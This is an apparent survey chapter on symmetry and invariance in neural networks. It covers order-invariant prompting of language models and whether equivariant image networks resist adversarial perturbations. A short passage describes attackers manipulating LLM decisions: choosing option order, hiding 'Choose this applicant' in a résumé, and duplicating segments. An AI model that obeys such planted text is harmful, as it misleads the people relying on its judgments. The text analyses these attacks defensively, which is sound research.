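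McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested GPT-2 and versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, none with more than 13 billion weights, on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. They also ran each unmodified model with the options in normal and reversed order. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy with the set method fell between the share of questions the unmodified model got right in both orders and the share it got right in at least one, except for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which fell below that range. For some models, they also compared accuracy on MMLU with the set method to the unmodified model's accuracy in each of the 24 possible orders. With the set method, the Llama 2 models scored within or above the middle half of the scores from those orders, but Llama 3 scored about as low as it did in its worst order.

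They suggest that accuracy suffers because the method involves less computation, because an option's tokens can no longer draw on earlier options, and because the models never saw several tokens with the same position in training. In a test with ten documents, one of which held the answer, splitting the documents into only a few groups worked best, but the guarantee then covers the order of some documents and not of all ten.

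Training on inputs in the new format can recover the lost accuracy. Brown and McIlroy fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in set format. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which they had not used in training, rose above the share of questions that the original model had got right in at least one of two orders. This worked only when training pushed the correct answer's score above those of all the wrong ones, and the standard training objective lowered accuracy. Cheng and colleagues instead trained their modified models to match the answer probabilities of the originals. The share of questions answered correctly in every order was 2 to 4 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

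Set-LLM changes the model further. It keeps the shared numbering and the blocking between options, but otherwise lets every token in the prompt draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. A model needs training to work this way. Egressy and Stühmer trained five models with one to eight billion weights, first on about 10,000 general instructions and then on each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. These are some of their results, with the ordinary models trained on the same data:

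| Model and benchmark | Ordinary, average order | Ordinary, worst order | Ordinary, vote over all orders | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, SIQA (3 options) | 74.33% | 63.97% | 75.38% | 76.15% |
| Gemma 2B, ARC (4 options) | 56.32% | 26.88% | 60.15% | 65.02% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SIQA | 80.77% | 73.90% | 81.12% | 81.47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 83.04% | 64.51% | 85.32% | 84.13% |

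SIQA questions are about social situations, and each has three options, which can be arranged in six orders. An attacker who chose the order would lower the ordinary Gemma 2B's score by more than ten points but would not lower Set-LLM's. Set-LLM also beat the vote in 16 of 20 comparisons. Much of its large lead on ARC with Gemma 2B comes from the general instructions, since it scored 57.76% without them. Egressy and Stühmer call Set-LLM the first language model of its type with this invariance, although Set-Based Prompting had provided the same guarantee for existing models a year earlier.

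### Averaging over orders instead

The vote in the table runs the model once for every order of the options and takes the most common answer. Like the averaging over transformed inputs in the first section, it is exactly invariant, as long as the way ties are broken doesn't depend on the order. But the number of runs grows quickly, from six for three options to 24 for four. Evaluating Gemma 2B on ARC took 358 seconds in the ordinary way, 365 as Set-LLM and 8,621 with voting.

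Averaging only over rotations takes less compute than averaging over every order, but the result is not fully invariant. With three options A, B and C, the rotations of ABC are ABC, BCA and CAB. The other three orders, ACB, CBA and BAC, are rotations of one another. This reduces an attacker's choice from six prompts to two groups, which may still give different answers.

Liu and colleagues compared such remedies on a decision model of their own with 1.7 billion weights. They use the name tree attention for the combination of shared positions and blocked attention. The figures are averages over seven datasets, and the last column gives the gap between average and worst-order accuracy:

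| Method | Runs per question | Average accuracy | Loss in the worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1 | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
| Two rounds of training with shuffled options | 1 | 68.6% | 9.8 points |
| Average over two random orders | 2 | 68.3% | 7.0 points |
| Average over eight random orders | 8 | 68.7% | 3.5 points |
| Tree attention, no retraining | 1 | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention, trained | 1 | 67.9% | 0 |

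Shuffling the options during training barely helped, another case of a network learning a symmetry only partly from examples. Averaging raised accuracy slightly but left a gap. With 151 options, the unmodified model took 41 milliseconds for a typical question, tree attention took 44 and averaging over all rotations took 4,785. One averaging method scores each option alone, then averages over a shortlist. It was exactly invariant but processed 14 to 32 times as many tokens as the unmodified model.

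*One Pass, Any Order* (2026) also applies this pair of changes, to ranking recommendations. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) applies them to prompts with several questions, and proves that reordering one question's options does not change the answers to the others.

All these designs require access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only query a model through a company's server has to average over orders or sort the options first. *DeciForm* notes that deterministic sorting also makes the answer independent of the original order, and it requires only one run. However, a small change in wording can change the sorted order abruptly, as with the standard poses described earlier. In alphabetical order, "apple" comes before "old wooden chair" and "red brick", but "ripe apple" comes after both. The model is still sensitive to order, and an attacker who can reword an option can still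 influence that order.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. On a real computer, reordering the segments can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the rounding errors described earlier. With blocked segments and a 16-bit number format common in language models, LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer in all 24 orders for 93.3% of the questions that Cheng and colleagues tested. With 32-bit numbers, or with 16-bit numbers added in a fixed order, the figure was 100%. The unmodified model reached only 48.0% with 32-bit numbers, so higher precision alone is not enough to make the model indifferent to order. If the model picks its words at random, two runs can still produce different text, even though the theorem guarantees the same probabilities in every order.

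The guarantee covers only the order of whole marked segments. The order of words within a segment still matters, as it should. Numbering the options voids the guarantee, because moving the apple from first to last changes its segment from "1. apple" to "3. apple". McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that adding numbers raised accuracy, so leaving them out sacrifices some accuracy.

The guarantee does not stop an attacker who can write or add segments. A candidate could hide the sentence "Choose this applicant" in a résumé, and the guarantee would only ensure that the sentence had the same effect in all six orders. Submitting a résumé twice could also help the candidate. If the final token gives equal weight to every segment, adding a duplicate to three résumés raises the copied résumé's share of the total from a third to half, because it now fills two of the four segments.

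Options that refer to other options also cause difficulty. Hanna and Feng tried scoring each option in a separate prompt, which is also independent of order. On 78 MMLU questions with options such as "all of the above", this was 12 to 23 points less accurate than asking in the usual way. With Set-Based Prompting and tree attention, the model can still compare the options when it processes the tokens after the set, but it processes "all of the above" without access to the options it refers to.

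## Does symmetry help against small pixel perturbations?

The invariance theorem does not cover small pixel changes, and experiments on whether symmetry protects a network against them have given mixed results. Wang and colleagues report large gains from rotation-equivariant layers. Other studies found no benefit, or found that networks became easier to fool as they became more invariant.

### Rotation layers without adversarial training

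Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, without using any adversarial examples. They compared ordinary convolutional networks of 4 and 10 layers with four modified designs:

- The parallel network replaces the first layer with two branches, one ordinary and one equivariant to quarter-turns, and passes both sets of maps to the next layer.
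- The three-branch network adds a branch that applies the same filters to the image at several sizes.
- The weighted network has the same three branches but blends their outputs in proportions that it learns during training.
- The cascaded network applies ordinary and equivariant layers one after the other.

The three-branch network was the most robust of the five under both FGSM and PGD, on both datasets. To see what each branch contributed, Wang and colleagues tested them separately on CIFAR-100. These are the accuracies under PGD:

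| Branches | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 2.49% | below 1% |
| Ordinary and scale | 21.34% | 1.38% |
| Ordinary and rotation | 24.72% | 3.81% |
| All three | 29.62% | 6.04% |

The gains depended on how the network combined its branches. At the larger values of ε, the accuracy of the 10-layer weighted and cascaded networks fell below 15% under FGSM and almost to zero under PGD, although these networks also contained equivariant layers.

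None of these four designs is equivariant as a whole, because the ordinary filters break the rotation symmetry. Wang and colleagues therefore also built networks in which every convolution is equivariant to quarter-turns. The 10-layer version gave their best results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 73.01% | 67.09% | 60.23% | 44.93% |
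| PGD | 64.96% | 52.37% | 37.80% | 12.46% |

It beat the 4-layer version at every ε. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit builds up from layer to layer when the symmetry holds throughout.

### How large were the perturbations?

Tests on CIFAR-10 usually set ε to 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 allows fewer than three steps. The fully equivariant network's 52.37% at ε = 0.03 is therefore a better guide to its robustness than its 64.96% at ε = 0.01.

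For the partly equivariant networks, most of the gain disappears near the usual limit. Wang and colleagues attacked images from CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 types of corruption such as fog, blur and noise. These are the average accuracies over all 19:

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28% | 1.34% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Parallel, rotation | 13.59% | 3.28% | 0.81% | 0.23% |
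| Parallel, rotation and scale | 2.95% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Weighted | 3.01% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Cascaded | 2.76% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At ε = 0.01, the rotation branch nearly doubled the accuracy. At 0.03 it doubled it, but the network was still wrong on more than 99% of images. The three-branch network, which had been the most robust on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, did worse than the baseline at every ε. Even on images altered only in brightness, it scored 8.38% at ε = 0.01 against the baseline's 14.79%. Wang and colleagues mention the reversal but do not explain it. If adding scale symmetry generally made a network less sensitive to pixel changes, the effect should not reverse when the images are slightly brighter.

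They also compared the fully equivariant network with an ordinary one that had gone through adversarial training:

| Network | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.03 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | PGD, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 66.1% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 42.1% |
| Equivariant, standard training | 67.09% | 52.37% | 60.23% | 37.80% |

Wang and colleagues call their network superior under FGSM and competitive under PGD. The PGD figures matter more, because an attacker who can compute one gradient can compute several. Under PGD, the equivariant network trails by 2 points at ε = 0.01, 1.6 points at ε = 0.03 and 4.3 points at ε = 0.05. Coming this close without adversarial training would still be a considerable achievement if the results hold up under stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues say they did not measure how much computation group convolutions require, so it is unknown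 whether this approach would save any.

### Equal gradients are not small gradients

Wang and colleagues explain their results by the gradient of the network's margin, which is the predicted class's score minus a rival's. This gradient measures how fast the margin changes with the pixels. When it is short, small pixel changes have little effect on the margin.

Their first theorem is that this gradient has the same length at every point of an orbit. For an invariant network and quarter-turns, this holds because turning the image turns its gradient in the same way, which rearranges its entries without changing their sizes.

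But gradients of equal length need not be small. If we multiply all the outputs of an invariant network by 1,000, it stays invariant and its gradients still have equal length along each orbit, but they are 1,000 times as long. (The margin also grows by a factor of 1,000, so the labels become no easier to change.) Some invariant classifiers, however, do have labels that are easy to change. Suppose a classifier labels a pair of numbers by the sign of sin(1000(x₁ + x₂)). Swapping the numbers never changes the label, and the gradients at (1, 5) and (5, 1) have the same length, yet changing the sum by about 0.003 is enough to flip any label.

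The theory also includes two inequalities that would connect symmetry to smoothness, but neither has a valid proof. According to one, averaging the gradient over the orbit changes it much less than a small perturbation of the input does. The product x₁x₂, which is invariant to swapping x₁ and x₂, is a counterexample. Its gradient is (5, 1) at the point (1, 5) and (1, 5) at the point (5, 1), so the average is (3, 3). Averaging therefore changes the gradient at (1, 5) by 2.83, whereas an input perturbation of size 0.01 changes it by 0.01.

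The other inequality states that the gradient varies much more when a perturbation leads away from the orbit than when it follows the orbit. The argument for it shows only that symmetry does not limit the variation away from the orbit, not that this variation is large. For example, the sum x₁ + x₂ is symmetric, but its gradient is the same everywhere. Even if the inequality were true, it would not help the defender, because the network would be sensitive in exactly the directions that a pixel attack uses. Also, the orbit of an image under quarter-turns contains at most four separate images, so a small perturbation cannot follow it.

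The theorem about equal gradients does not cover the scale branch, because resizing an image changes distances. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue informally that combining several sizes smooths the gradient.

### What a CLEVER score measures

The same paper claims that symmetry gives tighter robustness bounds under CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an input can move before its label changes. Let gⱼ(x) be the margin over rival class j, and let Lⱼ be the length of the longest gradient of that margin within a distance r of x. Moving the input by a distance t, with t below r, can lower the margin by at most Lⱼt. The network therefore cannot switch to class j until t reaches gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ. The score is the smallest of these distances over all the rival classes:

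CLEVER(x) = minⱼ gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ.

If the closest rival trails by 2 and the longest gradient is 4, the score is 0.5. (The way to measure the gradient's length depends on how one measures the perturbation. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the length is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.)

If Lⱼ were known exactly, this would certify robustness for distances up to r. But finding the longest gradient of a deep network is very hard, so CLEVER computes gradients at a sample of points and estimates the maximum using extreme value statistics. If the sample misses a steep region, the estimate of Lⱼ is too low and the score is too high.

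For example, suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, and the radius r is 0.5. The margin is 1 until the input reaches 0.1, then falls to −1 over a width of 0.0001 and stays there. If we sample 1,000 random points between −0.5 and 0.5, there is a 90% chance that all of them land on flat parts, where the gradient is zero. No extrapolation from those zeros would reveal the drop, so we would estimate that the whole radius of 0.5 is safe, although the label changes just beyond 0.1. FGSM and PGD would also fail here, because a zero gradient gives them no direction to follow. Zero gradients can therefore cause both a high CLEVER score and a failed gradient attack, even when a small change to the input would change the label.

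The CLEVER score is the same throughout an orbit, but it can still be low. Wang and colleagues publish no CLEVER scores for their networks, so only the theory supports their claim of tighter bounds.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it. A convincing test of a defence therefore includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. These might restart from many random points, maximise a different quantity, or search without gradients. Wang and colleagues report only FGSM and PGD, and do not give the number of PGD steps. They list testing only common attacks and small datasets as a limitation.

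The accuracy they report depends on the attack they use. Replacing FGSM with PGD lowered the fully equivariant network's accuracy by 8 points at ε = 0.01 and by 32 points at ε = 0.10. We can't tell from this how much further an adaptive attack would lower it. A valid certificate, such as one from randomized smoothing, would put a lower bound on accuracy.

The paper's only other measurement is the largest perturbation that leaves a prediction unchanged. For two example images, it was 0.44 and 0.15 with the parallel network, and 0.16 and 0.05 with the ordinary network. Two images are too few to support a general conclusion.

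### An earlier test found no benefit

In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) compared three types of rotation-equivariant network with ordinary networks that had the same number of weights. FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, completely fooled both kinds of network in almost all cases. Dumont et al. concluded that the equivariant designs added no significant robustness to such attacks.

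Their CIFAR-10 network used group convolutions that respect quarter-turns and reflections, so this finding is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 73% under FGSM. However, Dumont and colleagues report the finding in a single sentence, with no figures and no perturbation sizes. The missing sizes matter especially for DeepFool, which can keep enlarging its perturbation until the label changes. A more robust network would therefore require a larger perturbation, but would not necessarily lower the attack's success rate.

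They reported spatial attacks in more detail. The attacker could rotate an image by up to 10 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction. The figures are the share of attempts that changed a correct label:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.2% | 3.4% (quarter-turns), 20.5% (all angles) |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet | 6.8% | 5.7% |

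The quarter-turn group does not include rotations this small, so the architecture does not guarantee the improvement measured on CIFAR-10. The improvement also did not grow with the amount of symmetry. On MNIST, a Harmonic Network, which is designed for rotations by any angle, was easier to fool than the ordinary network. Equivariance made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 against an attack that slightly bends parts of the picture. The attack succeeded 83.1% of the time on the equivariant network and 83.4% on the ordinary one.

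### Does more invariance mean less robustness?

In *You can't have it all*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) looked for a trade-off between invariance to rotation and robustness to small pixel perturbations. They trained ordinary and group-equivariant versions of standard image networks on randomly rotated images, widening the range of angles in steps up to ±180 degrees to vary how invariant the networks were. They then measured how often each network's prediction stayed the same under random rotations and under PGD attacks.

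As the training range widened, the networks became more stable under rotation and less stable under PGD. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained on the full range lost more than half of its robustness at ε = 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. Shifts, alone or combined with rotations, produced the same pattern. The trade-off also appeared in group-equivariant networks, despite their built-in symmetry to quarter-turns.

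The trade-off also appeared in the other direction. When Kamath and colleagues used adversarial training with a larger ε, the networks withstood stronger pixel attacks but changed their labels more often under rotations and shifts. In another experiment, they first trained networks on shifted images, which made them more stable under shifts, but adversarial training at 8/255 then undid that gain.

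These experiments compare training methods, so they do not isolate the effect of a built-in symmetry. A network that has to learn every orientation from examples may fit each one less well and place its decision boundaries closer to the images. Kamath and colleagues found that the average distance to the boundary shrank as invariance grew. An architecture that is invariant without extra training might not have that effect.

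They also present a theorem, but it does not establish the trade-off. In their model, an input has one feature x₀ that matches the label with probability p, and d weak features that are each slightly correlated with the label. The attacker can move every weak feature by 4/√d, which is just enough to make one class look like the other. Rotations rearrange the weak features and leave x₀ unchanged. The theorem applies to a classifier whose accuracy is at least 1 − η under every attack of this size. Kamath and colleagues point out that as p approaches 1/2 and η approaches zero, this classifier's accuracy approaches 75% under random quarter-turns and 50% under random half-turns.

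No classifier can come close to that limit. The attacker is allowed to change nothing, so the classifier would have to be right about both the original inputs and attacked inputs that look the same but have the opposite label. Combining this with a step in the proof gives η ≥ 1 − p, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed p. A classifier that reads only x₀ achieves accuracy p under attack if d > 16, and it has the same accuracy under every rotation. So in this model the most robust classifier loses no stability under rotation, though it may lose accuracy on ordinary inputs because it ignores the weak features.

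### A bright dot and a dark dot

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a much simpler example of how a built-in symmetry can make a classifier fragile. The example uses two images of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit. Each image is grey (0) except for a single pixel, which is bright (1) in one image and dark (−1) in the other. The two pixels are in different places.

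A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the image by the sign of the sum. Without a symmetry requirement, the best weights are 1 at the two dot positions and 0 elsewhere. The images differ by 1 in each of two pixels, so they are √2 apart. The boundary lies halfway between them, about 0.71 from each.

A shift-invariant linear classifier has to give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the sum of the pixels. This is 1 for the bright dot and −1 for the dark one. Lowering every pixel of the bright image by 1/784 brings its sum to zero. The size of this change is

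√(784 × (1/784)²) = 1/28 ≈ 0.036,

which is about a twentieth of 0.71. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the difference is even greater. The attacker has to change pixels by 0.5 to defeat the first classifier and by 0.0013 to defeat the second.

Singla and colleagues put both dots in the same place and define the margin as the whole gap between the classes. For images of d pixels, the margin is 2 for the ordinary classifier and 2/√d for the shift-invariant one, so the symmetry reduces the margin more as images get larger.

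The loss of robustness comes from requiring the classifier to be both linear and invariant. A nonlinear rule can be invariant without being fragile. For instance, a classifier could add the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and decide by the sign of the sum. Shifting the image doesn't change the sum, which is 1 for the bright dot and −1 for the dark one. An attacker could bring the bright dot's sum to zero by lowering the dot to 0.5 and another pixel to −0.5. This change has size 0.71, and no smaller change works, so the rule is as robust as the unrestricted linear classifier.

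Whether a network learns a robust or a fragile rule therefore depends on its design and training. Singla and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network that averages over all positions learns the fragile rule, with its boundary where the pixels sum to zero. A fully connected network, which has no weight sharing, learns a boundary halfway between the two images. Networks of ordinary size behaved as the theory predicts. With both dots in the same place, fooling the fully connected network took a perturbation of size close to 1, while fooling the convolutional one took about 1/√d.

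### Shift invariance on real images

Singla and colleagues' most informative test on real images changes one feature of a network at a time. They trained networks on MNIST with a single convolutional layer, whose 1,000 filters were as large as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Wrapping more of the image around its edges gives each filter more positions, until the network is invariant to every shift. From the fully connected network to the fully invariant one, the share of images that kept their label after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, but the more invariant networks were less robust to PGD attacks.

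Fully connected networks were also more robust than shift-invariant ones on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with similar accuracy on unaltered images. The evidence from larger networks is weaker. On ImageNet, the early network AlexNet was the least shift-invariant of the convolutional networks and the most robust. Vision transformers were less shift-invariant and more robust than the convolutional networks they were compared with. But these networks differ in many other ways, and Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical basis for comparing the networks' invariance.

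The data can also reverse the result. Singla and colleagues made two artificial datasets and measured the average perturbation needed to fool each network. In one, the examples were random vectors at right angles to one another. In the other, they were waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. With 50 examples per class, the results were:

| Data | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
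|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a random vector produces vectors in many new directions, and a shift-invariant network has to give them all the same label. Shifting a wave only produces a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, both of which already belong to its class. Here the symmetry matches a pattern in the data and more than doubles the robustness. From a further experiment, Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that robustness depends on the gap left between the classes, not the number of directions that the data fill.

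### One fragile statistic in a quantum model

The sum of the pixels was fragile because many tiny changes to them add up. Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026), in *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, found a similar weakness in a model with rotation symmetry. A quantum machine-learning model encodes an image in the state of a set of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, applies adjustable operations to that state, and measures it to get a label. This model reads the image at eight evenly spaced points on each of many concentric rings. Turning the image by 45 degrees moves every value one place along its ring and leaves the prediction unchanged.

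Krumtünger and colleagues worked out which information survives this symmetry. The model can use only the correlations

Cᵣₛ(k) = Σₐ xᵣ,ₐ xₛ,ₐ₋ₖ,

where xᵣ,ₐ is the value at position a on ring r. In words, turn ring s by k places, multiply it by ring r point by point and add up the products. These correlations include information about each ring's average brightness and about the pattern around it. For a ring with just four points, 3 1 0 0, the average is 1 and the products of neighbouring values add up to 3. Rotating the ring to 0 3 1 0 changes neither number. Shuffling it to 3 0 1 0 keeps the average but reduces the sum of products to 0.

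To find out which information the model used, they trained it on ordinary images and tested it on altered ones. Scrambling the images in a way that preserved every correlation did not affect accuracy on any of the five datasets, as the theory predicts. Two other changes did affect it. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Unaltered | Values shuffled within each ring | Ring averages removed |
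|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images (10 classes) | 98% | 84% | 82% |
| MNIST without the digit 9 | 84% | 35% | 55% |
| Rotated Fashion-MNIST | 72% | 42% | 43% |
| CIFAR, frogs and aeroplanes | 76% | 69% | 72% |

The shuffling destroys most of the visible picture but keeps the ring averages. The model scores 84% on shuffled microscope images, so it can recognise most of them from little more than those averages.

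They then tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the target. The attacker trains a substitute network on similar data, computes adversarial examples for it and uses them against the target. Examples from a simple linear classifier were enough to fool the quantum model. Models trained only on shuffled images were consistently about as vulnerable as the standard model or more so. Models trained on images without ring averages were more robust, but less accurate on ordinary images. These results suggest that the averages are the main weakness. Raising every point on a ring by ε raises the ring's average by the full ε, and an attacker can do this without knowing how the image is oriented.

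Krumtünger and colleagues therefore trained the model on ordinary images but discarded the ring-average component at the final measurement. This improved robustness to attacks from all four substitutes they tried and preserved accuracy on ordinary images better than adversarial training did. Discarding the averages helped more than adversarial training against attacks from two convolutional substitutes, but less against attacks from the linear substitute, which had supplied examples for the adversarial training.

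Rotation does not affect a ring's average, so the model has the same symmetry with or without that component. The gain in robustness came from changing which invariant information the model used. But none of the substitutes was built to attack the modified model, and an attacker who knew about the change could target the remaining correlations. Krumtünger and colleagues leave attacks that use the quantum model's own gradients to future work.

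## Can a network be too invariant?

An invariant network ignores some changes to its input, and it fails if one of those changes alters the right answer. For example, if someone redraws a 3 as a 5 and the network still answers "3", it is wrong. Researchers call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. The pixel attacks in the previous section instead change the network's answer while the right answer stays the same. A test that only counts changes in the network's answer therefore cannot detect excessive invariance.

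### New pictures with the old scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the term and showed how severe the failure can be in networks with no special symmetry. They built an image classifier that can run backwards. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information, uses some of the numbers as class scores and ignores the rest. They then combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first.

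This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, where the reversible network had an error rate of 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's 30.4%. A gradient search found similar pictures, with approximately matching scores, for ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot be run backwards.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which doesn't reward a network for using more evidence once it can predict the label. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position revealed the class. An ordinary network learned to label such images perfectly, but it mislabelled 73.8% of test digits without the pixel. When they used background textures as the clue and then shuffled them, the error rate reached 87.8%.

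As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to make this impossible. This reduced the reversible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test.

### Robust within too large a radius

Jacobsen and colleagues put no limit on how much the image could change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, object that this allows the trivial attack of replacing an 8 with any other digit that the network misclassifies as an 8. They therefore require the change to stay within a limit ε, as in ordinary pixel attacks.

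A network can make errors because it is robust to changes that are too large. Suppose it gives the same answer for every image within distance ε of an image x, and let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into an image of another class. If ε is larger than ε*(x), some image within ε of x has a different correct label. A network that labels x correctly must then mislabel that image.

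A smaller radius avoids this error but may leave harmless changes unprotected. Suppose the nearest image that people read as a 5 is 0.3 away from a particular 3, and the same 3 with heavier strokes is 0.5 away. If a network labels the original 3 correctly, robustness within 0.2 doesn't guarantee that it will also label the heavier 3 correctly. Any radius large enough to include the heavier 3 also includes the 5, which the network would then label as a 3. Avoiding this conflict for every image would require a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then label any image by its nearest labelled example.

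The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, then the only image dataset on which networks withstood large perturbations. For each digit, a program found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

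All the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling does not explain their disagreement about the altered ones. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At 0.4, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones succeeded. An automatic attack that could change a few pixels by any amount succeeded 55% of the time and changed an average of 26 pixels.

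On the successful alterations, defended networks agreed with people less often than an undefended one did:

| Network | A few pixels, any amount | Every pixel, up to 0.3 | Every pixel, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another MNIST defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Adversarial training at 0.3 is meant to protect only against the attack in the middle column. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that such training increases this vulnerability.

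Tramèr and colleagues also examined a network proven to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic alterations at this limit, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the manual alterations, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is mathematically correct, but it shows that the label stays the same, and for these images the label should have changed.

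Training can have this effect even when the radius is not too large. Networks trained against pixel changes smaller than 0.1 were also more vulnerable than the undefended network to the larger alterations. It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 32/255 can alter what people see, but the usual limit is 8/255.

When Tramèr and colleagues taught networks the task's real symmetries by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training, the networks' labels matched people's more often, though still less often than the undefended network's did. They attribute excessive robustness to clues in MNIST that predict the label and persist through large pixel changes but don't define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8. Rotating or shifting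 a digit barely changes this number, so rotation and shift symmetry would not prevent a network from relying on it.

### A wrong group and an incomplete invariant

In these experiments, training produced the excessive invariance. A designer can also build it in by choosing the wrong group. For example, a digit classifier that is invariant to half-turns cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9. Removing half-turns from the group fixes this.

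Even with the right group, a network can confuse images from different orbits. A complete invariant gives two inputs the same value only if they lie in the same orbit, and the usual ways of pooling over orientations are incomplete. Suppose a filter responds to an image with the values (3, 1, 2, 0) in its four orientations, and to another image with (3, 0, 2, 1). Quarter-turns move these values around cyclically. No such shift turns one row into the other, because the 3 is followed by a 1 in the first row and by a 0 in the second. But several natural summaries cannot tell them apart:

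| Summary, with positions wrapping round | (3, 1, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of x(n) x(n+1) | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of x(n) x(n+2) | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of x(n) x(n+1)² | 7 | 11 |

The third and fourth summaries are part of the autocorrelation, which multiplies the row by a shifted copy of itself and adds up the products. A row and its reversal have the same autocorrelation, and the second row here is a shifted reversal of the first. If a filter is symmetric about an axis, reflecting the image reverses the order of the filter's responses. A network that kept only the autocorrelations of such filters' responses could not distinguish a "b" from a "d", although neither letter is a rotation of the other.

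The last summary separates the rows because it multiplies three values together. For the first row it is 3×1² + 1×2² + 2×0² + 0×3² = 7, and for the second it is 3×0² + 0×2² + 2×1² + 1×3² = 11.

A classifier as a whole should not be complete, because it has to give all handwritten 3s the same label. Completeness is useful in the layer that removes the effect of the group, because it keeps different orbits distinct and lets later layers learn which ones belong together. If that layer is incomplete, it merges some orbits, and later layers cannot separate them again.

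### The triple-correlation layer

Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, propose replacing max-pooling over the group with a full set of such three-way products. For cyclic shifts, their layer computes

T(i, j) = Σₙ x(n) x(n+i) x(n+j)

for every pair i and j. The last row of the table is T(1, 1). Shifting x only changes the order of the terms, so every sum is invariant. For other groups, combining transformations takes the place of adding positions.

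To see why these sums are enough, think of the row as a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more cycles along its length. Each wave has a size and a phase, which records where its peaks fall. The autocorrelation determines the sizes but not the phases. The triple correlations determine the sizes and also the combination

phase(j) + phase(k) − phase(j+k)

for the waves with j, k and j+k cycles. A shift changes the phase of each wave in proportion to its number of cycles, so it cancels out of this combination.

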